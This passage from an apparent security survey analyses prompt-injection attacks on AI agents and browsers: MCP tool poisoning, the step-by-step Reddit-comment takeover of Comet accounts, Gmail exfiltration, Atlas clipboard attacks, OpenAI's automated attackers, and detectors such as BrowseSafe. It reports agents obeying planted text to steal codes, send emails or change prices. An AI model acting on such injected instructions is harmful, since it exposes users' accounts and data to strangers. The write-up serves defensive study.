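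Invariant Labs had proposed a more specific safeguard: the client would store a fingerprint of each description and stop if it changed. More than a year later, none of the kits that Shaikh and Montaruli tested did this. The two researchers sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected:

- The maintainers of MCP's own development kit replied that hosts should protect users from rug pulls by reviewing tool calls.
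- LangChain, the most downloaded of the tested kits, replied that it was supposed to pass on the information exactly as received.
- Microsoft replied that its AutoGen kit treats MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes the Haystack kit, expects its users to vet servers themselves, but agreed to make its documentation clearer.

Each reply is reasonable on its own. A development kit cannot determine which instructions a user would want, and an owner who turns a server malicious can do harm through its code or output without changing its description. But if every party leaves the checking to someone else, the user depends on the model. User review is a weak substitute for those checks when the approval window hides part of the call, as Cursor's did.

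Fingerprints would stop at least the simplest rug pulls, with almost no overhead. Scanning descriptions is less reliable. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner caught 20 of their 45 attacks and missed those written in another language, phrased as a company policy or delivered through the tool's output.

### Old injection or a new weakness?

Willison argued that these problems arise whenever a model has tools and reads text from strangers, so they are not inherent to MCP. Earlier research supports him. In 2023, Iqbal and colleagues found the same mechanism in ChatGPT's plugins, along with a mild form of shadowing and the conditions for a rug pull.

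MCP changed who controls the connection between models and tools. OpenAI ran the plugin store, wrote the software that loaded the plugins and trained the model, so it could have fixed the problem alone. With MCP, different organisations may write the server, list it in a registry, build the host and train the model. A poisoned server can also work in many hosts without changes. These are the usual drawbacks of an open standard, and older software stores such as npm have similar problems, but an npm package does not normally come with text that a model may treat as instructions.

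MCP's launch clearly prompted this research. Invariant Labs published its attack four months later, and the tests and scans that followed needed real servers to study. They added little to the basic idea of indirect injection, but they showed how its success depends on where the injected text appears and how seldom anyone checks that text.

The same design has begun to reach browser agents through WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to visiting agents. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older models with newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions generally worked less well on the newer models. Two attacks that exploited how pages register tools still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on average, so better models alone are unlikely to stop them.

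## Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet put an agent inside the browser where its user was already signed in to email, shopping and bank accounts. Perplexity released it to a limited group on 9 July 2025. Sixteen days later Brave, a rival browser maker, reported that an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account.

Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar. It can read the open page, fetch other pages, search the browsing history, and click and type. Perplexity's servers run the agent's sessions, but the browser and its cookies are on the user's computer.

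### From a Reddit comment to an account takeover

Artem Chaikin, an engineer at Brave, found the flaw. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how the attack works:

1. The attacker posts a Reddit comment containing instructions for an AI assistant. A spoiler tag, which people normally use to cover plot details, hides the text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A Comet user opens the page and clicks the button for a summary.
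3. Comet sends part of the page's text, including the hidden comment, to the model.
4. Following the comment, the assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address.
5. It opens Perplexity's login page with an extra dot at the end of the domain name. This leads to the same site, but the browser treats it as a different domain, where the user is not logged in. The assistant enters the email address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
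6. The assistant opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
7. It posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.
8. The attacker reads the reply and logs in to the user's Perplexity account.

The user does nothing after clicking the button. Comet posts the stolen data in an ordinary Reddit reply, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive it.

Asking for a summary was enough to trigger the attack because the assistant had to read the page, and strangers had written much of it. Comet passed their words to the model without separating them from the user's request. It also let the assistant keep all its browser tools, although summarising an open page requires none of them. Access to unneeded tools was probably the easiest weakness to avoid. An assistant that chose its tools before reading the page, as in AgentDojo's best defence, could not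 have opened Gmail.

The same-origin policy did not prevent the attack either. It stops scripts on Reddit from reading a Gmail page, but here the assistant opened Gmail as the user would, read the one-time code into the model's context, and posted it on Reddit.

### The disclosure and Perplexity's answer

Brave's post gives this timeline for 2025:

- 25 July: Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity.
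- 27 July: Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix.
- 28 July: Brave tests again and finds the fix incomplete.
- 11 August: Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish.
- 13 August: a final test suggests that the flaw is patched.
- 20 August: Brave publishes.

Brave later added that further testing had shown Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported the problem again.

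Perplexity said that it had patched the flaw and that no user data had been compromised. As far as Brave could tell on 13 August, the patch stopped the attack Brave had demonstrated but not similar ones. The claim about user data is plausible, since Brave found the flaw within weeks of a limited release and reported no victims, but only Perplexity had the records to check it.

Brave found the flaw while comparing Comet with a competing browsing agent that it was building into its own assistant, Leo. Competing with Perplexity gave Brave a reason to look for weaknesses in Comet and to describe them in strong terms. This doesn't cast much doubt on the finding, because Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and a firm it had hired had already made similar attacks work.

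### The audit before the launch

Trail of Bits tested Comet's AI features in April 2025, three months before the launch, but published its results only in February 2026. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page.

One of them made the theft look like part of writing the summary:

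1. The attacker's page tells the assistant that the article is in three parts, which it must fetch and combine before summarising.
2. The assistant opens the address of the first part. The attacker's server redirects it to Gmail, and the inbox loads because the user is logged in.
3. The assistant fetches the other two parts.
4. To combine them, it opens another address on the attacker's site, with the text of all three parts written into it. The first part is the user's email.

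The assistant never received an instruction to open Gmail or steal anything. If a legitimate page had split its text into parts, the assistant might well have had to follow instructions like the ones it did receive.

The other attacks used false authority. One page claimed to need the text for an abuse check. Another claimed to need it for a safety validator, which then reported that the content was safe. In a third attack, a forged user message gave the assistant permission to share personal data with the attacker's site, and a second page used that permission.

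A fake system warning worked when it contained spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident, but the assistant recognised it as fraudulent when they corrected the spelling. This result is hard to explain. Trail of Bits gave no success rates for any of the attacks.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet Brave's attack in July also started with a summary and read the user's Gmail. Perplexity had probably blocked the particular attacks it had seen without reducing the assistant's access. Trail of Bits had recommended giving agents only the permissions they need, and Brave recommended much the same in August.

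Trail of Bits did its commissioned audit before Brave's work, but the public did not know about it. Brave published its findings after the launch and Trail of Bits published six months later, so the audit appeared to confirm a problem that Brave had discovered.

### Screenshots and other browsers

On 1 October 2025, the day before Perplexity made Comet free to everyone, Brave reported a second prompt injection vulnerability in the browser. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. An attacker could write instructions on the page in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person was unlikely to notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib published the method on 21 October in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Unlike the image attacks of 2024, it did not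 require calculating how to alter individual pixels, but it worked only if the user took a screenshot of a page containing the instructions.

The same post covers Fellou, another agentic browser, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The attack worked even if the user only asked the assistant to go to a website, without requesting a summary, because Fellou then sent the page's text to its model. At the end of October, Chaikin and Sahib reported a flaw in a third browser in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, after withholding the details at Opera's request.

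Other teams attacked Comet that autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reports that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity later raised its classification of that flaw. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) discusses a test by the security firm LayerX in which Comet encoded private data and sent it to an outside server. Encoding the data got it past Perplexity's checks, much as encoding had got names and addresses past ChatGPT's in ShadowLeak.

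The academic paper *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) cites the Reddit attack as a reason for building a tool that generates prompt injections and tests them in a live browser.

Perplexity changed the product in response to such concerns. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, the company began showing users a record of the agent's actions and added safeguards around logins and purchases. Evoke Security (2025) reports that Comet also asks for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or placing an order. A check before logging in might stop Brave's attack at the fifth step, but it would not stop the attack with the three-part article, in which the assistant only opens pages.

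### BrowseSafe

In November 2025, researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University published BrowseSafe, a prompt injection monitor for browser agents, and a benchmark for testing such monitors. The monitor scans the raw text of a page before the agent can act on it. If it detects an injection, the software replaces the page with a notice that omits the attacker's words, so the agent can't follow them while explaining the problem to the user.

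To build the benchmark in *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users to learn what such an agent typically reads. They then generated 14,719 pages, about half of them malicious, and set aside 3,680 for testing. Each page has anonymised text from a real website inside newly written HTML. The attacks are artificial, with some placed in hidden parts of the page and others worked into the visible text by a language model.

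The researchers also added harmless distractors, such as hidden form fields and code comments, to both malicious and harmless pages. Ordinary websites are full of these, and without them a detector could score well by treating all hidden text as an attack. Across more than 20 detectors, average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to malicious and harmless pages, was about 90% on pages with no distractors and about 81% on pages with three. The first figure is rough because only 44 test pages had no distractors.

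Attacks in visible text were harder to detect than hidden ones. Average detection accuracy was about 92% for instructions in hidden data fields and about 75% for instructions in rewritten paragraphs. Brave's demonstrations had drawn attention to hidden text, but attackers may do better with visible text that seems to belong on the page.

BrowseSafe's own detector, a fine-tuned version of a small Qwen model, caught 84.1% of the attacks (its recall), and 97.8% of its warnings were correct (its precision). Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

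F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe scored 0.904, compared with 0.863 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.855 for GPT-5 at their best settings. It took less than a second per page, while Sonnet took 23 to 36 seconds. The researchers aimed for false alarms on 1% of harmless pages, but the published scores imply a rate closer to 2%.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe because it had trained on pages from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would do at least as well after the same training. They also retrained their detector with some kinds of example left out:

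| What the detector had not seen in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 0.905 |
| The websites used in the test | 0.935 |
| The types of attack | 0.863 |
| The places on the page where attacks appear | 0.788 |

An attacker who puts the text somewhere new therefore has a good chance of getting past BrowseSafe. The detector was weakest on attacks in languages other than English, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 89% to 96% for the other ten attack types. It also could not read images, so it offered no protection against the screenshot attack that Brave had published a month earlier.

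BrowseSafe splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. This helps it find an attack anywhere on the page but increases false alarms. If each piece of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a page split into ten pieces would be blocked almost 10% of the time.

Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, who work for a company that sells security products, reported in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (December 2025) that 36% of their disguised attacks got past the detector.

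### BrowseSafe++

In October 2026, Perplexity and Purdue published a much larger benchmark in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It has 38,675 pairs of pages, most of them with injections that a deployed browser agent had come across on real websites. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains the injection, so a detector can't do well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain topics or in certain layouts.

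The researchers used the pairs to train two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, which they call BrowseSafe-Guard. Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's score for page *x*, with *x*⁺ the attacked page and *x*⁻ its clean twin. Training minimises

½ [BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + *λ* Softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises the detector for misclassifying either page. The softplus term adds a penalty that grows when the attacked page fails to score at least *m* higher than its twin, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

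Chen and colleagues tested detectors on 9,175 pairs in four views: HTML, Markdown, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. They checked that each injection survived in every view. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 and, in brackets, the share of clean pages wrongly flagged.

| View | BrowseSafe-Guard | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.3 (1.4%) | 91.6 (14.3%) | 86.5 (4.0%) |
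| Markdown | 93.3 (7.4%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 84.9 (3.8%) |
| Accessibility tree | 93.0 (5.8%) | 91.6 (13.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) |
| Screenshot | 93.3 (6.1%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best general-purpose model tested on screenshots, scored 78.7 and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pages. Guard handles images, which BrowseSafe did not, but like BrowseSafe it had the advantage of training on the same benchmark.

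Its false alarms would still be a nuisance. At a false-alarm rate of 7.4% per page, an agent that read ten harmless pages in Markdown would hit at least one false alarm about 54% of the time, if the errors were independent. A stricter threshold lowers the rate to 0.9% per page, or about 8% over ten pages, but also lowers F1 to 90.6.

The view also affects which attacks a detector finds. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single text view and 87.7% when a warning in any of the three text views counted, although this approach also includes the false alarms from all three.

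BrowseSafe++ covers dozens of languages, but Chen and colleagues don't report detection scores by language. English appears in about 91% of the test injections, so a high overall score could hide poor results in other languages. The benchmark may also leave out the subtlest attacks, because the researchers relied on models to decide which real pages contained an injection. They queried three leading models twice each and kept a page only if at least four of the six answers were yes.

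Models often followed injections that they could detect. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification test. They counted partial compliance as following, such as adopting a tone the attacker had asked for. Even so, the result is a good argument for a separate monitor that can block the page, since an agent may follow an injection that it can recognise.

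The researchers then tested how well Guard protects an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and rewrote the injection after each failure.

| | Without Guard | With Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success rate, up to 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success rate, up to 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
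| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

Guard slowed the attacker but rarely stopped it, and its false alarms kept the agent from completing some ordinary tasks. The attacker received detailed feedback on what had gone wrong, which real attackers seldom get. Many of the attacker's goals were mild, such as changing the agent's answer.

The choice of model affected the attacker's success rate more than the detector did. On the same tasks, the automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 without Guard 30.7% of the time. For goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, the rate was 7.9%, compared with 66.7% for Flash-Lite with Guard.

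## OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025, two months after Brave described the Reddit attack on Comet. Brave published its screenshot attack on Comet the same day. By then, security researchers knew which attacks to try on a new agentic browser, and OpenAI knew to expect them.

### What the agent could reach

Atlas ran only on Macs at first. A chat panel beside each page automatically received the page's content, and an experimental agent mode let ChatGPT click and type in the user's own browser. According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison (2025) quoted on launch day, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It had no access to the user's files, other programs, saved passwords or autofill data.

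These limits would block some known attacks. Rehberger's malware attack on Claude needed a download, and Shapira and colleagues had stolen a Facebook password that the browser filled in automatically. The limits would not have stopped the attacks on Comet, which used email accounts the user was already logged in to.

Atlas also used ARIA tags, the labels that site owners write for screen readers, to work out what the buttons and menus on a page do. Sighted visitors don't normally see these labels, so a hostile site owner could put text in them meant only for the agent.

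Willison called the risks "insurmountably high" and did not intend to trust any such product until researchers had attacked it thoroughly. The main defence seemed to be having the user watch the agent at all times. Watching it was dull, and Willison compared agent mode to a beginner learning to use a mouse.

### The first demonstrations

Within two days, people were posting attacks on Atlas. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, describes one that used the clipboard:

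1. The attacker builds a web page whose buttons secretly copy a malicious link when someone clicks them.
2. The agent clicks a button while working on the user's task, and the link replaces whatever the user had copied.
3. Later, the user pastes into the address bar, expecting something else, and lands on a fake login page.
4. The user enters a password and a one-time code, which the attacker collects.

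The demonstration covered the first two steps. The theft in the last two would depend on the user pasting the link and falling for the fake page. But the agent only had to click a button, so training it to ignore planted instructions would not help much. Rehberger had likewise got Operator to leak data through an action that looked harmless.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that other researchers changed the agent's behavior by hiding a few words in a Google Doc, but mentions no stolen data in these cases. Making an agent print a planted phrase or change its answer is the easiest kind of successful attack, and it proves that the agent will follow a stranger's text. Stealing data takes more steps, which gives the developer's safeguards more chances to stop the attack.

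The early demonstrations confirmed that Atlas had the expected weakness, but they achieved less than Brave's attack on Comet, in which a single comment led to a stolen account.

### An unsolved problem, according to OpenAI

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, answered the critics on X the day after the launch. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said he expected attackers to spend considerable time and money exploiting it. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) quoted the statement at length and responded to each part.

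Stuckey described several layers of defence. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added systems to detect attacks, and set up a rapid response to new attack campaigns. Willison liked the rapid response because OpenAI can watch for a new attack across all its users and block it quickly, though the first victims would still suffer. He was less impressed by overlapping defences, since "in application security 99% is a failing grade" and attackers will look for whatever gets past all of them.

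Atlas also gave users two controls. The first, **logged-out mode**, ran the agent without the browser's existing cookies, so it wasn't signed in to any website unless the user approved a login. An attacker who hijacked a logged-out agent would have little to steal. Willison thought this mode was very sensible and already worked in a similar way with coding agents.

Stuckey recommended logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. This advice is reasonable but incomplete, because even a trustworthy site can contain a lot of text written by strangers. Attackers had already reached agents through Gmail and GitHub, which most people would consider trustworthy.

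Atlas also kept Operator's **watch mode**, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user moved away. In two informal tests, one on GitHub and one on a bank's website, Willison switched to another program and the agent carried on. These tests can't establish how often watch mode failed, but a bank's website is clearly a place where it should work.

Stuckey's long-term aim was for people to trust the agent as they would trust their most security-aware colleague. Willison objected that an AI system, unlike a colleague, faces no consequences for abusing that trust. Stuckey also wanted people to learn to use agents responsibly, as they had needed to learn with computers when viruses spread in the early 2000s. Willison doubted that ordinary users ever did learn this, and thought that phones had become safer because they tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right,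 logged-out mode protects users more than advice to be careful does.

### Should OpenAI have released it?

If the problem has no solution, it's reasonable to ask why OpenAI released the browser. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan in December that people had good reason to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted, whereas an agentic browser lets a page's content influence its actions. Eriksen thought automated testing would catch obvious failures but wouldn't change that.

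George Chalhoub of University College London worried that users could import all their passwords and browsing history from Chrome so easily that they would not understand what they were agreeing to. Chalhoub also told Nolan that a hijacked browser agent could extract all of a user's passwords. That claim seems too strong for Atlas because its agent mode could not access saved passwords, although it could presumably read a password in an old email.

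When Fortune asked OpenAI to respond in October, the company pointed to Stuckey's statement. In a fuller answer in December, it compared prompt injection to scams, which are not expected to disappear either. OpenAI aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions to deal with their email.

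The comparison with scams is partly sound. People use email despite phishing, so the lack of a complete cure isn't enough reason to withhold a product. But a phishing email has to fool a person, who may notice something odd, while an agent can read and act on a malicious email that its user never sees. Following the advice also means not handing over a whole inbox, a chore people would like to delegate. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do, and OpenAI had published neither figure for Atlas.

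### The automated attacker

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated Atlas's agent after discovering a new class of attacks. A language model had found them. OpenAI had trained this model to write injections, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

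1. The attacking model works towards a harmful goal, such as making the browser agent send an email or transfer money.
2. While reasoning, it drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection. It returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again. It does this several times before settling on a final version.
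5. Training rewards the attacking model for success, so it gets better at writing injections in general.
6. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against the best attacks, concentrating on those that still work. The agent learns to ignore them and stay with the user's request.

The attacker therefore learns from the simulator within one attack, and training changes the model itself over many attacks. Simpler automated searches reword an attack until it works, but they don't train the model.

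Reinforcement learning suits this problem because a hijacking can take many steps, and the attacker may find out only at the end whether it worked. Most earlier automated attackers looked for simple failures, such as a particular phrase in the output or a single wrong tool call. OpenAI's attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human red team nor outside researchers had reported.

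One of its attacks began with a malicious email in the user's inbox, which instructed the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as a genuine instruction and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

This attack could do harm without sending private data out of the account, so a safeguard that looks only for stolen data would miss it. OpenAI's agents are also supposed to ask before sending an email, and the post doesn't explain why that step didn't stop the resignation email. The user would soon notice, though, because the requested reply was missing.

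OpenAI deliberately gave its attacker advantages that outsiders lack. The most important is access to the agent's private reasoning, which users can't see. When an injection fails, an outside researcher may see only that the agent carried on as normal, while OpenAI's attacker can see whether the agent overlooked the text, recognised it as an attack, or nearly obeyed it. Each of these calls for a different change to the injection. OpenAI also knows how its defences work and has far more computing power to search for attacks.

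This gives OpenAI a fair chance of finding a weakness before a criminal does. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and the December post omits most of what they would need to judge it. OpenAI did not report how many attacks it tried or how often they succeeded against either the old agent or the retrained one. It also published no test of whether the retrained agent resisted kinds of attack that were not in its training. The retraining may have helped a great deal, but the only evidence in the post is a single example.

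### GPT-Red

The measurements came in July 2026 with a stronger attacker, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The company trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve together. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure. A varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting its attacks and for completing their original tasks. Without the reward for completing tasks, a defender could have scored well by refusing to do anything.

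Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as an email, a banner on a web page, part of a file or a tool's output. As the defenders got better, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this training as on some of its largest post-training runs, and kept GPT-Red for internal use.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a copy of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues had described. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The post doesn't include the number of attempts on either side, so part of the gap may exist because a program can try far more often than a person.

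A second test targeted a live system, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal who can build a close enough imitation of a product could do the same, without access to any model's private reasoning.

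OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every main model since GPT-5.3. One of these versions had discovered an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which apparently imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals.

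### From 3.77% to 0.21%

OpenAI reports two rates for each model: one for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer, and one for indirect injection, which is the danger in a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added less flattering indirect results on 3 August. Later models have followed:

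| Model | Results published | Attack success rate, indirect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figure for Astra, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the one for GPT-6 Sol. Both models failed against about 0.01% of direct attacks. Astra improved substantially on indirect attacks, but someone using GPT-6 Sol a month later got little more protection than GPT-5.6 had offered.

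These figures are averages over OpenAI's own test scenarios, so they do not measure a real user's risk of theft. GPT-Red was also used for both training and testing, and a model trained against one attacker should do well against that attacker again, even in new scenarios.

An outside test supports this caution. Gray Swan, the firm that helped run the public competition, tried 1,810 attacks selected from its contests earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had failed on 0.21% of attempts, as it did against OpenAI's attacks, the success rate over 15 attempts would have been at most about 3.2%. Astra must therefore have been weaker against Gray Swan's attacks than against OpenAI's. The contests took place before Astra's release, so attackers who study Astra may do even better.

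Another of OpenAI's tests produced a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol. During a browsing task, the model could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, and neither is 3.77%. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the attackers did.

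Meanwhile, old tests had stopped being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that a version of Sol released on 6 August resisted every known attack in a test of connected services. GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% of them. OpenAI dropped the test from the Astra report, much as Anthropic retired its first browser test for Claude.

OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had seen resistance to jailbreaks get worse and had adjusted what the models refuse. A newer model can therefore lose some of the resistance an older one had. Jailbreaks come from the user, though, so the decline isn't evidence that a web page can hijack GPT-6.2 more easily.

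### What a low rate means to a persistent attacker

If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the formula applied earlier to Claude Opus 4.5 gives these chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | *p* = 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | *p* = 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about 18 attempts at the higher rate and about 330 at the lower rate. The measured results for Opus 4.5 were lower than the formula predicts, so the true chances may be lower, though an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

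An attacker can also target many people once instead of one person many times. If 10,000 agents read a malicious email and the average rates hold for that email, it would hijack about 377 agents at the higher rate and 21 at the lower. This estimate doesn't require the attempts to be independent. The improvement would spare most of the victims, but sending the email costs almost nothing, so hijacking 21 agents could still be worthwhile for the attacker.

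That is why limits on what an agent can do remain important even as models improve. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, restricts the product's features so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. Such a setting protects only the routes it covers, as researchers showed in November 2026 when they leaked chats through HTML previews.

Confirmation requests are another limit, and they prevent some harms better than others. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but no outside attacker. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, the same change reduced them from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% before and 4.5% after. Unlike a purchase, a leak may have no obvious point at which to ask for approval,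 as Rehberger had found with Operator.

### The end of Atlas

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would retire Atlas, with a target date of 9 August. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, attributes the decision to OpenAI's plan to combine ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding tool Codex in one desktop program, and to its wish to cut side projects as it competed with Anthropic. Stan does not list security as a reason.

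OpenAI shut down Atlas but kept its agent. It moved some of the browser's features to the desktop program and others to a Google Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). The desktop program has its own browser, which can log in to accounts and download files. Agents can also work in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, as Operator did.

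The move may have removed some of Atlas's protections. OpenAI had barred Atlas's agent from downloading files, which ruled out attacks like the one that installed malware through Claude. If an agent can download files in the new browser, such attacks become possible again, and stopping them depends more on the model and on any checks OpenAI places around downloads.

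## Agentic browsers and the rule that keeps websites apart

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which lets people safely keep a bank's website and a stranger's web page open side by side. By early 2026, several companies had released browsers whose agents could get around this policy, so researchers could compare the designs.

### Two tabs and an agent

The policy depends on what counts as the same website. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page *w* as

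*o*(*w*) = (scheme, host name, port number)

The scheme is the HTTP or HTTPS part of the address. Two origins are the same only if all three parts match, so the HTTP and HTTPS versions of a page have different origins. The browser lets a script on one page read data from another only if both pages have the same origin.

Suppose a user has a bank open in one tab and a discussion forum in another. The same-origin policy stops a script on the forum from reading the bank balance. The user can still copy the balance into a forum reply, because the policy restricts scripts and not people.

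An agent can do the same copying:

1. A stranger writes a forum post that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asks the agent to reply to the post.
3. The agent reads the post, follows the instructions and reads the balance in the bank tab.
4. It types the balance into the reply box and submits it.

No script has read anything from another origin, just as none did when a Reddit comment sent Comet's assistant to Gmail. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such a browser, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Training like that OpenAI gave Atlas's model makes the third step less likely but doesn't restore the barrier between websites.

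### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026. They put test pages on two domains. The pages stated which animals a fictional Alice liked, so an agent's answer to a question about Alice showed which pages it had read.

Some test pages contained an iframe, which displays one web page inside another. Websites often use iframes for advertisements. If the frame and the surrounding page come from different sites, the same-origin policy keeps them separate.

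| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
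| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

In any of the first four, a successful injection could take data from one site and enter it on another. Copilot read other tabs without asking but couldn't type into pages, which removed the most direct way to leak what it read. Firefox had the most cautious design. Its AI received page text only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page, and the user could see the exact prompt.

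The researchers got the whole attack to work in Atlas's agent mode. The user visits the attacker's page, which displays another site in a frame, and asks for a summary. The agent includes the frame's contents in its summary and types the summary into a self-submitting form on the attacker's page. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing data from the page around it. The reverse version is more worrying because many sensitive sites block other pages from framing them, while ordinary pages often contain frames from advertisers.

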